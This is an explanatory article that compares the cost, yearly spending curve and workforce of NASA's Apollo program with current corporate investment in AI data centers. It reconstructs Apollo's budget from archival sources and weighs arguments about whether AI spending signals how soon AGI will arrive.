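# The Apollo program's spending and workforce compared with investment in AI

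## What is being compared, and why

The Apollo program was the effort by NASA, the US civilian space agency, to land people on the Moon. Congress funded it from 1960 to 1973, and it is still the usual yardstick for how much a country can spend on a single technical goal. Executives, journalists and investors now compare it with spending on artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that spending goes to data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. Some people make the comparison only to show how large AI spending is. Others also draw conclusions about how soon AI will match human ability, which requires much more argument.

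### The two efforts in outline

NASA was considering a crewed lunar landing as early as 1959. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked whether the country had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon. NASA could say yes quickly because it already had early studies, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, a budget reconstruction by a nonprofit that promotes space exploration. On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely before the end of the decade.

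Apollo 11 landed the first crew on the Moon in July 1969, a little over eight years after President Kennedy proposed the goal. Five more crews landed, the last on Apollo 17 in December 1972. NASA stated in its budget proposal of 1973 that the program had met its objectives and needed no money for the following year. A single government paid for the whole program, which cost $25.8 billion in the dollars of the time. By the usual count, about 400,000 people worked on it at its peak.

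Unlike Apollo, the AI effort has no founding speech. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle do most of the US spending on AI infrastructure, which should come to about 2% of the US economy in 2026, according to Forbes Hrvatska's *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a* (2026). These companies compete with one another, and several also compete with laboratories that rent their machines, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

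The closest AI has come to an Apollo-style announcement was in January 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined President Trump to present Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers in the United States. Even for this project, the first $100 billion was to come from private investors: OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati firm MGX (Goldman 2025). Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, objected at the time to treating Stargate as *the* Apollo project. He pointed out that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on data centers that year, and that Stargate's $500 billion covered many separate sites (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Stargate AI-1*).

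The research group Epoch AI defines a "Manhattan Project for AI" (after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb) by three features: the US government starts it, it pools the computing resources of private companies, and investment in computing reaches roughly the share of the economy that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. Today's AI spending meets only the third condition. The government is involved through permits, energy planning and the use of federal land, as El Diario Web's *Se invertirá más en centros de datos que en lo se gastó* (2026) notes, but it does not set the goal or fund the work.

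The goal of AI investment is also harder to state than Apollo's. In a blueprint for American infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) described the buildout as an ordinary market process in which people adopt a new technology and companies build the capacity to serve them. It cited railroads, the electricity grid and fiber optics as precedents. Yet in an interview that Fortune (2025) quoted, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the road to AGI makes Apollo look "almost small in comparison". Both descriptions can be true, because a data center can train an experimental model one month and serve paying customers the next.

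AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas, researchers who worked on AGI and international politics at Cambridge and Copenhagen, require human level or better in *every* cognitive domain. A system could meet OpenAI's definition years before it met theirs. Brockman calls AGI a "continuous process" and a milestone rather than an end point. AGI has no equivalent of the Moon landing, which let anyone with a television see that Apollo had succeeded.

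### Budgets, accounts and the size of an economy

Public money passes through several stages, and a figure for "spending" can come from any of them. An **appropriation** is the permission Congress gives an agency to commit money. An **obligation** is the commitment itself, typically a signed contract. An **outlay** is the payment. Suppose Congress appropriates $100 million for a rocket engine, and NASA signs a contract for $90 million and pays $30 million a year as the contractor delivers over three years. Spending for the first year could then correctly be given as $100 million, $90 million or $30 million, depending on the stage used.

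Nearly all of the Planetary Society's figures for Apollo are obligations taken from NASA's old budget requests. Each request lists what the agency obligated two years earlier, so the figures for 1967 are in the request for 1969. These are **fiscal years**, the twelve-month periods for which a government budgets. In the 1960s the federal fiscal year ran from July to June and was named for the year in which it ended, so fiscal 1966, when Apollo spending peaked, began in July 1965.

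Companies keep different books. **Capital expenditure**, or capex, is what a company spends on assets that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. **Operating costs** are what it uses up as it goes, including electricity and most salaries. Nearly every large figure quoted for AI is capex. Apollo's $25.8 billion, on the other hand, includes salaries and overhead along with the rockets. Anyone who sets one beside the other is comparing the whole bill for Apollo with part of the bill for AI. (There is an error in the opposite direction as well, since a company's capex also covers things that have little to do with AI.)

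The comparison also depends on whether Apollo's cost is adjusted for inflation. A **nominal** figure counts the dollars people actually paid, while an **inflation-adjusted** figure restates them at the prices of a later year. The Planetary Society uses a NASA price index for aerospace projects to estimate Apollo's cost at about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, roughly twelve times the nominal $25.8 billion. Comparing today's capex with the nominal figure would understate Apollo's relative cost by that factor, even if the two were otherwise comparable.

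Adjusting for prices doesn't account for the country being much richer than it was in 1966. **Gross domestic product** (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year, and dividing a year's spending on a program by that year's GDP gives the program's share of the economy. Levin and Maas put Apollo at about 0.4% of GDP at its peak. A *Wall Street Journal* comparison reported by El Diario Web gives 0.2%, which is closer to an average over the program's life. AI spending, at around 2% of GDP, is five times Apollo's share by the higher figure and ten times by the lower.

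It also matters whether a comparison is between two single years or between one year and a whole program. The journalist Derek Thompson compared one year with a whole program when he wrote that AI companies must fund a new Apollo program every 10 months. *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop* (Thompson, 2025) compares about $400 billion of infrastructure spending in a single year with about $300 billion for all of Apollo. The comparison is fair as long as the reader remembers that Apollo's spending was spread over more than a decade.

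### A claim about size

On August 1, 2026, at a conference at the University of California, Berkeley, Jasjeet Sekhon made a strong form of the claim that AI spending is larger than Apollo's. Sekhon is the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, and was previously a professor at Yale and chief scientist of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. When he took the DeepMind job, he called artificial general intelligence "a world-changing technology without precedent", as CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader* reported.

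At Berkeley, his interviewer asked whether the current level of capital spending could last. Sekhon called the buildout the biggest scientific bet civilization has ever made and said that it had "dwarfed the expenditures of the Apollo mission". He said it had also dwarfed the Manhattan Project and the building of the internet, and that only the railroads had taken more capital. The fullest record of his remarks is on the blog of Lightsource (2026), a company that sells purchasing software. Someone from the company attended the session and took the quotations from the video. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* also reports the comparison, more briefly, and the organizers' newsletter, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), lists Sekhon among the speakers with a recording of his session.

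Sekhon gave no unit in that passage. Lightsource later used adjusted dollars, reporting that the five big spenders were on course for $775 billion to $800 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, which would match the cost of the Apollo program about every five months. Sekhon's remark about the railroads suggests he meant share of GDP, because railroad investment is still larger by that measure.

Sekhon did not promise a result, and his claims about size do not establish when AGI will arrive. He said that revenues do not yet sustain the spending, and he warned of an "air pocket" in which the companies spend the money but the income does not arrive. He said the railroads were a different sort of gamble because engineers already knew how to build them and only the business case was in doubt. He tied the case for investing to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The Information,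 which first reported the talk, quotes him calling it a "key part of the investment thesis".

### A claim about time

The timing claim is that an effort this large should reach AGI soon. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) gave the reasoning for this claim before AI investment reached this scale, and its version is more careful than most.

Levin and Maas argue that if the US government had put 40% of GDP into military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935. The science was too young for anyone to know what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, that separate teams could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas say a problem has more "surface area" the more it divides into well-defined parts, and that more surface area lets money buy more progress.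 They describe a field as on the "runway" once the main theoretical breakthroughs have been made and the rest is engineering. A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo could then achieve in three and a half to eight years what would otherwise take more than ten.

To tell from the outside whether a field has reached the runway, Levin and Maas look at what well-informed people do with their money. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. If any research group could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach, some of those companies would presumably have funded that group. Levin and Maas concluded that the field had probably not reached the runway.

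The timing claim reverses that inference. If low spending was evidence that AGI was not close, high spending must be some evidence that it is, and spending is now very high. Levin and Maas put an Apollo-sized AI project at about $80 billion a year and thought private funders effectively could not afford it. Alphabet alone expects to spend as much as $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to The Next Web.

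They did not draw this conclusion, and their paper gives reasons for caution. They say there may be no runway, in which case AGI depends on one last idea that more money would not produce any sooner. They also cite the earlier Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 because it mistakenly believed the field was ready.

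The timing claim contains two arguments that people tend to treat as one. The first is that spending causes AGI to arrive sooner, because it buys more chips and engineers. The second is that spending is a sign that AGI is near, because people who know the field would not otherwise pay so much. Either could be true without the other. Companies might spend to build profitable products, with no view on AGI at all, and speed it up by accident. Or they might be right that AGI is close, even though their spending hardly changes when it arrives.

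Both arguments also depend on the choice of precedents. A **reference class** is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. One possible class for AI is Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which were large, urgent efforts that reached their goals within a decade. Another is the canals, railroads and fiber-optic networks, which were useful infrastructure but ruined a great many investors and had no scientific goal to reach. Sekhon's description of AI as a scientific bet fits neither class comfortably, because the infrastructure projects were not scientific bets, and Levin and Maas think that money speeds up a project only when most of the science is already done.

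People who accept the same spending figures still disagree about how to interpret them. Levin and Maas treat what rich and well-informed actors choose to fund as a fairly strong signal of how near AGI is. The investor David Cahn thinks the scale of spending reveals little about when AGI will arrive. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, he argues that the probability of AGI implied by the market's spending has diverged from the one scientists would reach from first principles. Others see the scale as a sign of a bubble. *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists the accelerating expenditure on data centers and chips among the warning signs.

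In October 2025, Thompson used his figure of one Apollo program every 10 months to argue that AI was a bubble. By the following March, the rapid growth of AI companies' revenues had made him doubt this, as he explains in *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’* (Thompson, 2026). The title quotes his interviewee, the investor Paul Kedrosky, who still thought it was a bubble. Kedrosky does not think the technology is frivolous. He told Thompson that the railroads were a very good idea, but owners still abandoned roughly half of the track laid in the peak years of the mid-nineteenth century.

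## Budget archives: what Apollo cost

Published totals for the cost of the Apollo program, unadjusted for inflation, range from $19.4 billion to $28 billion. The highest is 44% above the lowest, mainly because the totals count different things. Some leave out buildings and civil servants.

NASA's own cost experts couldn't settle how much Apollo cost. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019), Casey Dreier, chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, reports finding an undated agenda for an "Apollo Cost Consensus Meeting" in the agency's historical collection in Washington. In notes on the meeting, someone called the data "extremely sketchy", with discrepancies of typically 15% to 20%. The participants agreed to go back to the budget documents of the 1960s. Dreier found no sign that they did, so he did it himself, and *Space Policy* published a peer-reviewed version of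 his results in 2022.

### Where the five totals come from

In the 1960s NASA divided its budget into three accounts. Research and Development paid for rockets, spacecraft and mission operations. Construction of Facilities paid for buildings and launch pads, and Administrative Operations paid for civil servants and overhead. Nearly all detailed records of Apollo spending concern Research and Development, so a total near $20 billion usually covers only that account. A total near $25 billion also includes facilities, salaries and overhead.

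The $19.4 billion comes from a table in Richard Orloff's statistical reference *Apollo by the Numbers* (2000). Orloff drew on NASA's chronologies of the Apollo spacecraft, which date from the 1970s, and the NASA History Office put his table on its website. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service used it in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). The largest items she listed were $6.4 billion for the Saturn V rockets, $3.7 billion for the command and service modules (which carried the crews to lunar orbit and back), $2.2 billion for the lunar modules (which landed on the Moon) and $1.6 billion for flight operations.

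Stine noticed that another NASA web page gave $25.4 billion. Facilities, tracking and overhead explain most of the gap, although she reasonably suggested that analysts might differ over whether to count the first studies, the Skylab space station and the joint flight with a Soviet Soyuz in 1975.

The official figure for Apollo's cost, $25.4 billion, comes from written testimony that NASA gave Congress in early 1973 on its budget for the following year. Moon Hoax Debunked's *2.5 The true cost of Apollo* (2017) cites page 1271 of Part 2 of the House hearings for the figure. According to the catalogue record for the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *1974 NASA authorization* (1973), Part 2 contains the hearings that the Subcommittee on Manned Space Flight held from February 27 to March 26. NASA rounded its numbers, grouped them under a few broad headings and gave no amounts by year.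 Dreier (2020), in *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo*, objects that a single sum hides how spending varied over the program, and that nobody can adjust such a sum properly for inflation.

Dreier's own total for the Research and Development account is $20.6 billion, which he calls Apollo's direct costs. He adds $5.2 billion of indirect costs to reach $25.8 billion. He then reaches $28 billion by including $1.3 billion for Project Gemini, whose crews practiced meeting other spacecraft in Earth orbit, and $907 million for the robotic probes that mapped the Moon and examined its surface. NASA kept both outside the Apollo account, but Dreier argues that they belong in the cost of the lunar effort because the landing depended on them.

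### How Dreier rebuilt the accounts

He began with the obligations that NASA reported, two years in arrears, in its annual budget requests. His 2019 description gives these as the requests for fiscal years 1961 to 1974. With that lag, the set would stop at 1972. The notes to the published data, The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022), list the requests for 1962 to 1975 instead, which fits better. (Very little depends on this, since Apollo's obligations in 1973 were only $180 million.)

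Dreier then had to make the years comparable, because NASA's accountants kept changing their categories. In the very early 1960s they combined the development and purchase of engines for the Saturn rockets. Later they charged purchased engines to the rocket that used them and listed engine development separately. Dreier sorted each year's entries into the same categories and noted his choices in comments on spreadsheet cells.

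Apollo's share of buildings and overhead is harder to extract from the budget requests. As sources for it, The Planetary Society lists two internal summaries by NASA's budget office, an undated one, probably from 1969, that covers fiscal 1961 to 1968 and another that covers 1969 to 1973. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier splits the resulting $5.2 billion into $1.8 billion for construction, $2.5 billion for running the facilities and for overhead, and $0.9 billion for the network that tracked the spacecraft and relayed their data. A good part of the construction money went to Launch Complex 39 in Florida, the base for the Saturn V. NASA had already received $444 million for the complex and its support facilities by May 1963, according to testimony in *Moonport*, NASA's history of the launch sites.

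Where Dreier had to use his judgment, he tended to include spending rather than leave it out. He counted work on the Saturn rockets from before Apollo officially began, because NASA went on to use them mainly for the Moon. He also counted the Defense Department's share of the Saturn I in fiscal 1960, because he wanted to know what the landing cost regardless of which agency paid. His total for launch vehicles is therefore $9.4 billion, compared with NASA's $9.1 billion, which accounts for most of the $0.4 billion difference between his overall total and the official one. The raw data are public, so a reader who wants only NASA's spending can remove those entries.

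Dreier points out that his $25.8 billion agrees with NASA's testimony to within about 1.5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because his indirect costs come from summaries that NASA's finance staff had prepared for Congress. The later summary is dated February 27, 1973, the day the House hearings opened, so NASA probably used the same numbers in its testimony. If so, only the direct costs provide an independent check. The two accounts differ by about 2% on those costs, which is still close for records from the 1960s.

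Rockets were the largest direct cost, at $9.4 billion. The Saturn V took $6.6 billion of that, the smaller Saturn IB $1.1 billion, the early Saturn I $864 million, and separate engine development $880 million. NASA spent $8.1 billion on spacecraft, including $3.8 billion on the command and service module and $2.4 billion on the lunar module. The other $1.9 billion or so went to such things as navigation equipment and testing. The remaining $3.1 billion of direct costs paid for development and operations.

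These last figures are from Dreier's web table. His spreadsheet, *Project Apollo 1960*, lists $8.3 billion for spacecraft and $2.9 billion for development and operations, a shift of about $0.2 billion between the two lines. The totals are the same.

A NASA history reproduced in American Spacecraft's *Appendix A* puts the agency's cost for the ten Saturn I rockets it launched at $753 million, about $111 million below Dreier's figure. The Defense Department's share may explain part of the difference. The history's unit costs for the Saturn IB and Saturn V exclude all development, so multiplying them by the number of rockets would greatly understate what the program spent on them.

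### What is wrong with the $19.4 billion

Dreier tells readers not to use Orloff's table. The table's title includes the word "appropriations", but the entries for 1962 and 1973 are amounts that NASA requested, and the rest are obligations. The table shows no spending on the Saturn I before fiscal 1964, although that rocket first flew in 1961. The column for NASA as a whole covers only the Research and Development account, and its total is given as $56 billion although the entries add up to $41 billion. The table also doesn't account for changes in NASA's categories, so some columns contain a single number with no context. It omits all indirect costs.

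The oddest entries are for three sets of test flights in 1962. Dreier thinks the money for them was never spent. The amounts come from a budget request that NASA prepared in early 1961, and he suspects the agency later made the tests part of Gemini.

How much do these faults matter? One can get a fair idea from an older NASA table of the same family, which runs to June 1969 and which American Spacecraft's *Appendix H* reproduces. Its Apollo entries for 1963 match those in the funding appendix of NASA's chronology, as copied in Apollo Explorer's *Appendix 5*. The comparison below sets it against Dreier's direct costs. (The copy repeats the 1963 total under 1964 by mistake, so the 1964 amount here is the sum of its individual items.)

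| Fiscal years | NASA table to June 1969 ($ million) | Dreier, direct costs ($ million) | Difference ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 1 | 232 | 231 |
| 1962 | 160 | 496 | 336 |
| 1963 | 617 | 1,258 | 641 |
| 1964–69 | 15,309 | 15,339 | 30 |

Nearly all of the disagreement falls in the first four years, where it comes to about $1.2 billion, the same as the gap between $19.4 billion and $20.6 billion. (Dreier puts the shortfall in Orloff's direct costs at "nearly $1 billion", which is slightly low.) The missing money is almost entirely for rockets. Dreier lists $1,375 million for the Saturn family through 1963, while the NASA table lists $91 million. The doubtful test flights partly offset this by adding $108 million to the table, two thirds of everything it lists for Apollo in 1962.

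The $91 million is for ten Saturn I rockets in fiscal 1963, so Dreier's remark about zero spending before 1964 isn't quite true of the older NASA tables. Orloff's version has a column headed "Saturn I-C", and the chronology calls the rocket the "Saturn C-1", so the item may be listed under a garbled name.

From 1964 on, the two sets of figures hardly differ, and for 1965 and 1969 they agree to the nearest thousand dollars. Dreier is right that nobody should quote $19.4 billion as the cost of Apollo, but these tables are reasonably accurate for direct spending in the busiest years.

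### From the lowest total to the highest

The steps from $19.4 billion to $28 billion are consistent once the early rocket costs are located. Every amount after the first row depends on Dreier's reconstruction.

| Item | Added ($ billion) | Running total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Orloff's table | – | 19.4 |
| Direct costs missing from it, chiefly early Saturn work | 1.2 | 20.6 |
| Construction of facilities | 1.8 | 22.4 |
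| Running the facilities, salaries and overhead | 2.5 | 24.9 |
| Tracking and data network | 0.9 | 25.8 |
| Robotic lunar probes | 0.9 | 26.7 |
| Project Gemini | 1.3 | 28.0 |

NASA's $25.4 billion belongs just below the $25.8 billion line, with the same kinds of cost and a little less for the early Saturns.

The most useful total for a comparison with AI is $25.8 billion, because it covers the whole program and little else. Construction, the part of Apollo most like building a data center, accounted for $1.8 billion, or 7%. Most of the rest went on salaries, contracts and rockets that each flew once.

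### What people expected it to cost

The first serious estimates were very low. In April 1958 the Air Force's missile division proposed to land a man on the Moon by the end of 1965 for $1.5 billion. In *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, the historian John Logsdon suggests that the armed services gave unrealistic costs and schedules perhaps because they were trying to sell a program. He considers NASA's planning more conservative and, in the end, more realistic.

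NASA's cost estimates still varied widely. Late in 1960 its first administrator, T. Keith Glennan, thought Apollo would cost $15 billion, and he wanted someone to lay out the reasons for going to the Moon before the agency spent it, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the lunar spacecraft. In February 1961 a working group under George Low, a manager at NASA headquarters, estimated about $7 billion, with $3 billion for spacecraft and $4 billion for launch vehicles.

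Robert Seamans, who ran NASA's daily operations and had asked for Low's report, writes in *Project Apollo* (2005) that its technical findings were remarkably prescient but its cost estimates were too low. Low's group had left out Gemini and allowed far too little for facilities and operations. Its other estimates were also well short. By Dreier's count, the spacecraft cost $8.1 billion, nearly three times Low's estimate, and the rockets cost more than twice what he had estimated.

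James Webb, who took over from Glennan in February 1961, gave much higher estimates. On April 13, the day after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, Webb told a House committee that Apollo would cost between $20 billion and $40 billion over ten years, even without a crash program. A day later he gave President Kennedy an estimate of more than $20 billion. Kennedy thought it was too high and put off the decision, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*.

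A hobbyist's page, *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, retells a popular story about where Webb got his figure, taken from Piers Bizony's biography of him. In this account, NASA's staff first projected $10 billion. Webb objected that they were assuming everything would work every time, and they raised it to $13 billion. He then told Congress that Apollo would cost more than $20 billion and explained to his colleagues that he had put an "administrator's discount" on the number.

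Bizony's story is hard to reconcile with the dated documents. Low's group reported $7 billion in February, Webb told Congress $20 billion or more in April, and the next full study, in June, estimated $12 billion. Bizony may have compressed several conversations into one, or he may be referring to estimates that circulated informally in the spring. But the documents do support the story's main point, that Webb's public figure was far above his engineers' estimates.

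The June study was the most thorough. Seamans commissioned it in early May from his assistant William Fleming, whose team broke the mission into 1,200 tasks and estimated the time, staff and money for each. They concluded that NASA could land people on the Moon in 1967 for about $12 billion. They assumed a direct flight on an enormous rocket called Nova, which NASA never built, so their estimate was for a different mission from the one that flew. Still, the team knew the field and worked carefully, and its estimate was less than half of what Apollo eventually cost. Estimates for individual parts also began to rise early. According to NASA's account of Kennedy's dealings with Webb, the contractor's estimate for the command and service module had risen substantially by the spring of 1962, only months after the company won the job.

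Some of the larger figures from these years cover more than Apollo. According to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*, the $25 billion to $30 billion over five years that the press reported in June 1961 was Webb's estimate for the whole space program. In 1963 he presented a projection of more than $35 billion through 1970 for all of NASA's work.

American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives NASA's initial estimate as about $20 billion and the amount spent on Apollo as nearly $20 billion, but the second figure leaves out infrastructure and support. Apollo exceeded a $20 billion estimate by 3% if we count only Dreier's $20.6 billion of direct costs, and by 29% if we count the full $25.8 billion. Which comparison is fair depends on whether Webb meant to include facilities and overhead, and the range of $20 billion to $40 billion is too wide to show whether he did. It seems safer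 to say that Webb expected problems than that he knew what Apollo would cost.

### Costs outside every total

Even the $28 billion figure excludes Project Mercury, which put the first Americans in space, although Low's group expected most of the systems aboard a lunar spacecraft to grow out of Mercury's. It also excludes the missiles that launched Mercury, the Redstone and the Atlas, which the Army and the Air Force had paid to develop for other purposes. The Army had also supported Wernher von Braun's rocket team, which included veterans of Germany's wartime V-2 program, before the team moved to NASA. The only military spending Dreier includes is the Defense Department's share of the Saturn I in 1960.

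Other agencies also paid some of the running costs. According to *Moonport*, the Air Force was to fund maintenance and operations on Cape Canaveral, while NASA's launch office funded them on neighboring Merritt Island. NASA also budgeted for roads, power and tracking instruments that were formally Air Force requirements. The Navy's aircraft carrier USS *Hornet* recovered the Apollo 11 crew, and NASA's books omit whatever the Navy spent on such recoveries without billing NASA.

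Contractors spent their own money too. In the months before Kennedy's decision, NASA paid three companies $250,000 each to study designs for Apollo. *Chariots for Apollo* estimates that Convair spent about $1 million, General Electric $2 million and Martin $3 million. Together they spent roughly $6 million on work for which NASA paid $750,000. The money the companies put in themselves is tiny next to $25.8 billion, but it doesn't appear in any federal budget.

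Of the costs left out of the total, the cost of the missiles could change it most and is the hardest to account for. The United States would have built the Atlas and the Redstone even without a plan to visit the Moon. Leaving out their entire cost understates Apollo's spending, but including all of it would overstate the spending, and any share in between would be a guess.

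## Yearly budgets: the peak in 1966 and Apollo's share of federal spending

By the end of June 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, NASA had committed half of the $25.8 billion that Apollo would cost. The table below groups Dreier's figures for NASA's yearly obligations into direct costs (rockets, spacecraft, development and operations) and indirect costs (construction, overhead and tracking). Amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and some rows are off by one because of rounding.

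| Fiscal year | Direct ($ million) | Indirect ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Share of final cost committed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 57 | 0 | 57 | 0% |
| 1961 | 175 | 124 | 299 | 1% |
| 1962 | 496 | 385 | 881 | 5% |
| 1963 | 1,258 | 743 | 2,001 | 13% |
| 1964 | 2,280 | 893 | 3,173 | 25% |
| 1965 | 2,615 | 583 | 3,197 | 37% |
| 1966 | 2,941 | 393 | 3,334 | 50% |
| 1967 | 2,923 | 453 | 3,375 | 63% |
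| 1968 | 2,556 | 449 | 3,005 | 75% |
| 1969 | 2,025 | 429 | 2,454 | 84% |
| 1970 | 1,688 | 246 | 1,934 | 92% |
| 1971 | 902 | 210 | 1,112 | 96% |
| 1972 | 588 | 187 | 775 | 99% |
| 1973 | 83 | 97 | 180 | 100% |

Obligations rose more than tenfold in three years, from $299 million in fiscal 1961 to nearly $3.2 billion in fiscal 1964, then changed little over the four years through 1967. The Planetary Society dates the peak to 1966, which is correct for direct costs and for inflation-adjusted spending. Without adjusting for inflation, the total including indirect costs was about 1% higher in 1967, because indirect costs rose by $60 million while direct costs fell by $18 million. Inflation-adjusted spending peaked at roughly $42 billion a year, according to *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026).

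The decline in Apollo's funding was well under way before the Moon landing. In fiscal 1969, which ended on June 30, sixteen days before Apollo 11 took off, NASA committed 27% less to Apollo than it had two years earlier.

### Why spending fell before the landing

Spending on each part of Apollo peaked in a different year. Construction peaked at $638 million in fiscal 1964, the Saturn rockets at $1.54 billion in 1966, and the spacecraft at $1.28 billion in 1967. Development, support and operations peaked last, at $546 million in 1968. Total spending plateaued because spending on rockets and spacecraft rose as construction spending fell.

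Construction spending fell quickly. According to Dreier's figures, NASA had committed 95% of Apollo's construction money by the end of fiscal 1965. In NASA's *FY1967 Budget Estimates Volume 3 Construction of Facilities*, the budget plan for all crewed-flight construction drops from $199.8 million in fiscal 1965 to $21.4 million in fiscal 1966. American Spacecraft puts the cost of NASA's expansion for Apollo at more than $2.2 billion over the decade, with 90% of it spent before 1966.

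Spending on the rockets followed the same course a couple of years later. NASA had to design engines, test them, work out why they failed and redesign them. Once a design worked, the contractors were mostly building copies. In the older NASA table that American Spacecraft reproduces, separate engine development fell from about $166 million a year in 1964 and 1965 to $19 million in 1968. Spending on the Saturn V fell from $1.18 billion in 1966 to $534 million in 1969. By then NASA was flying astronauts on Apollo missions, which cost much less than developing the hardware had.

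The Planetary Society describes Apollo's spending, which peaked in 1966, as the classic cost curve of a development project, in which costs peak before the activity the project is meant to make possible. It adds that space projects without ample early funding leave hard problems unsolved, miss their deadlines and end up costing more. As evidence, Dreier cites Artemis, NASA's current program to return people to the Moon, which has received an average of about $6 billion a year since 2017. For most of that time, the yearly amount stayed the same regardless of the problems engineers faced. In 2019 he calculated that NASA's new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, had received $17.5 billion, while the Saturn V had received $60 billion by the same point in its development, both in 2019 dollars.

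Artemis is a weak test of whether early funding matters, though, because its budget was smaller than Apollo's as well as flatter. Nobody has run the better test, which would be a program with Apollo's total budget spread evenly over fourteen years.

Politics might also explain the fall, although the timing doesn't fit very well. By 1966 the Vietnam War and President Johnson's domestic programs were competing for the same tax dollars. NASA requested $5.58 billion for fiscal 1967, the president cut this to $5.012 billion, and Congress cut it further to $4.968 billion. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, Apollo came through "virtually unscathed", and the cuts fell on Apollo Applications, the program meant to follow it. These cuts help explain why no new program filled the gap as Apollo's costs declined, and why NASA's whole budget shrank too.

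In *Bubbles in Society*, Gisler and Sornette (2008) classify Apollo as a "societal bubble", in which shared over-enthusiasm leads people to invest more money and effort than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. In their view, such bubbles can benefit society because people take risks they would otherwise avoid. They also think Apollo's rather abrupt end was less surprising than it seemed.

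Spending rises steeply and then falls in both a bubble and an ordinary engineering project, so the shape of the total doesn't show which one explains Apollo's budget curve. The order of the separate peaks favors engineering, because fading enthusiasm alone would not make spending on construction fall two years before spending on rockets. Gisler and Sornette's bubble argument is stronger as an explanation of why the country spent so much in the first place and then funded nothing comparable.

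### How well Apollo fits the standard curve

People who estimate the cost of development programs often use a formula known as the Rayleigh curve. It is a lopsided bell that climbs fairly quickly to a peak and then tails off slowly. Chelson (2004), in *Rayleigh Curves A Tutorial*, gives the total spent by time *t* as

*V*(*t*) = *d*(1 − e^(−*at*²))

and the rate of spending at that moment as

*v*(*t*) = 2*adt* · e^(−*at*²).

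Here *d* is the final cost and *a* sets how quickly the project moves. The second formula equals 2*at*(*d* − *V*), where *d* − *V* is the cost of the remaining work. Spending rises at first as the project builds up the capacity to do the work, then falls as the work runs out. It peaks at *t* = 1/√(2*a*), and by then the project has always spent 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, of its final cost.

Apollo had committed 37% of its money by the start of fiscal 1966 and 50% by the end, so it had committed about 44% by the middle of the year. This is reasonably close to 39%, given how flat the curve was at the top.

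If the whole curve is fitted to start in July 1960 and pass the halfway mark in June 1966, as Apollo did, it peaks in August 1965, a month into fiscal 1966. Its running total stays within 7 percentage points of Apollo's. The gap is widest in June 1970, when NASA had committed 92% of the money and the curve reaches only 85%. In the early years the curve runs ahead, reaching $1.9 billion by June 1962, when NASA had committed only $1.2 billion. In June 1973, with Apollo's funding over, the curve is still about $1 billion short of the total. Apollo's funding also stayed high for longer, at $3.4 billion in 1967 compared with $2.9 billion on the curve.

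This is only a rough test of the curve. Estimators designed it for payments at constant prices, but Dreier's series consists of commitments at the prices of the time. Adjusting for inflation would raise the early years' share of the total, and counting payments instead of commitments would lower it. The fit also benefits from hindsight because the curve's halfway mark comes from Apollo's own accounts. Brown (2015) points out in *Accuracy of Time Phasing Aircraft Development Using the Continuous Distribution Function* that early research on such curves gave little guidance on how to choose their parameters. Estimators need that guidance at the start of a program, when nobody knows where the halfway mark will be.

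Spending on individual parts of Apollo was also less regular than the total. In the 1960s, engineers at NASA's Houston center had developed their own smooth spending curve, known as the beta curve. Smart (2007) uses the command and service module to illustrate how schedule changes make real spending jagged. His theoretical work also suggests that a delay adds most to a program's cost in the middle of the schedule, when funding peaks, which is presumably when the most people are waiting for the late part.

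### NASA's 4.4% and Apollo's 2.2%

NASA's share of federal spending is easy to mistake for Apollo's, which was about half as large. The official budget table in the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* gives NASA as a whole 4.4% of federal outlays in fiscal 1966, up from 1.2% in 1962. Stine's report for the Congressional Research Service gives Apollo 2.2% of outlays and 0.4% of GDP in its peak year.

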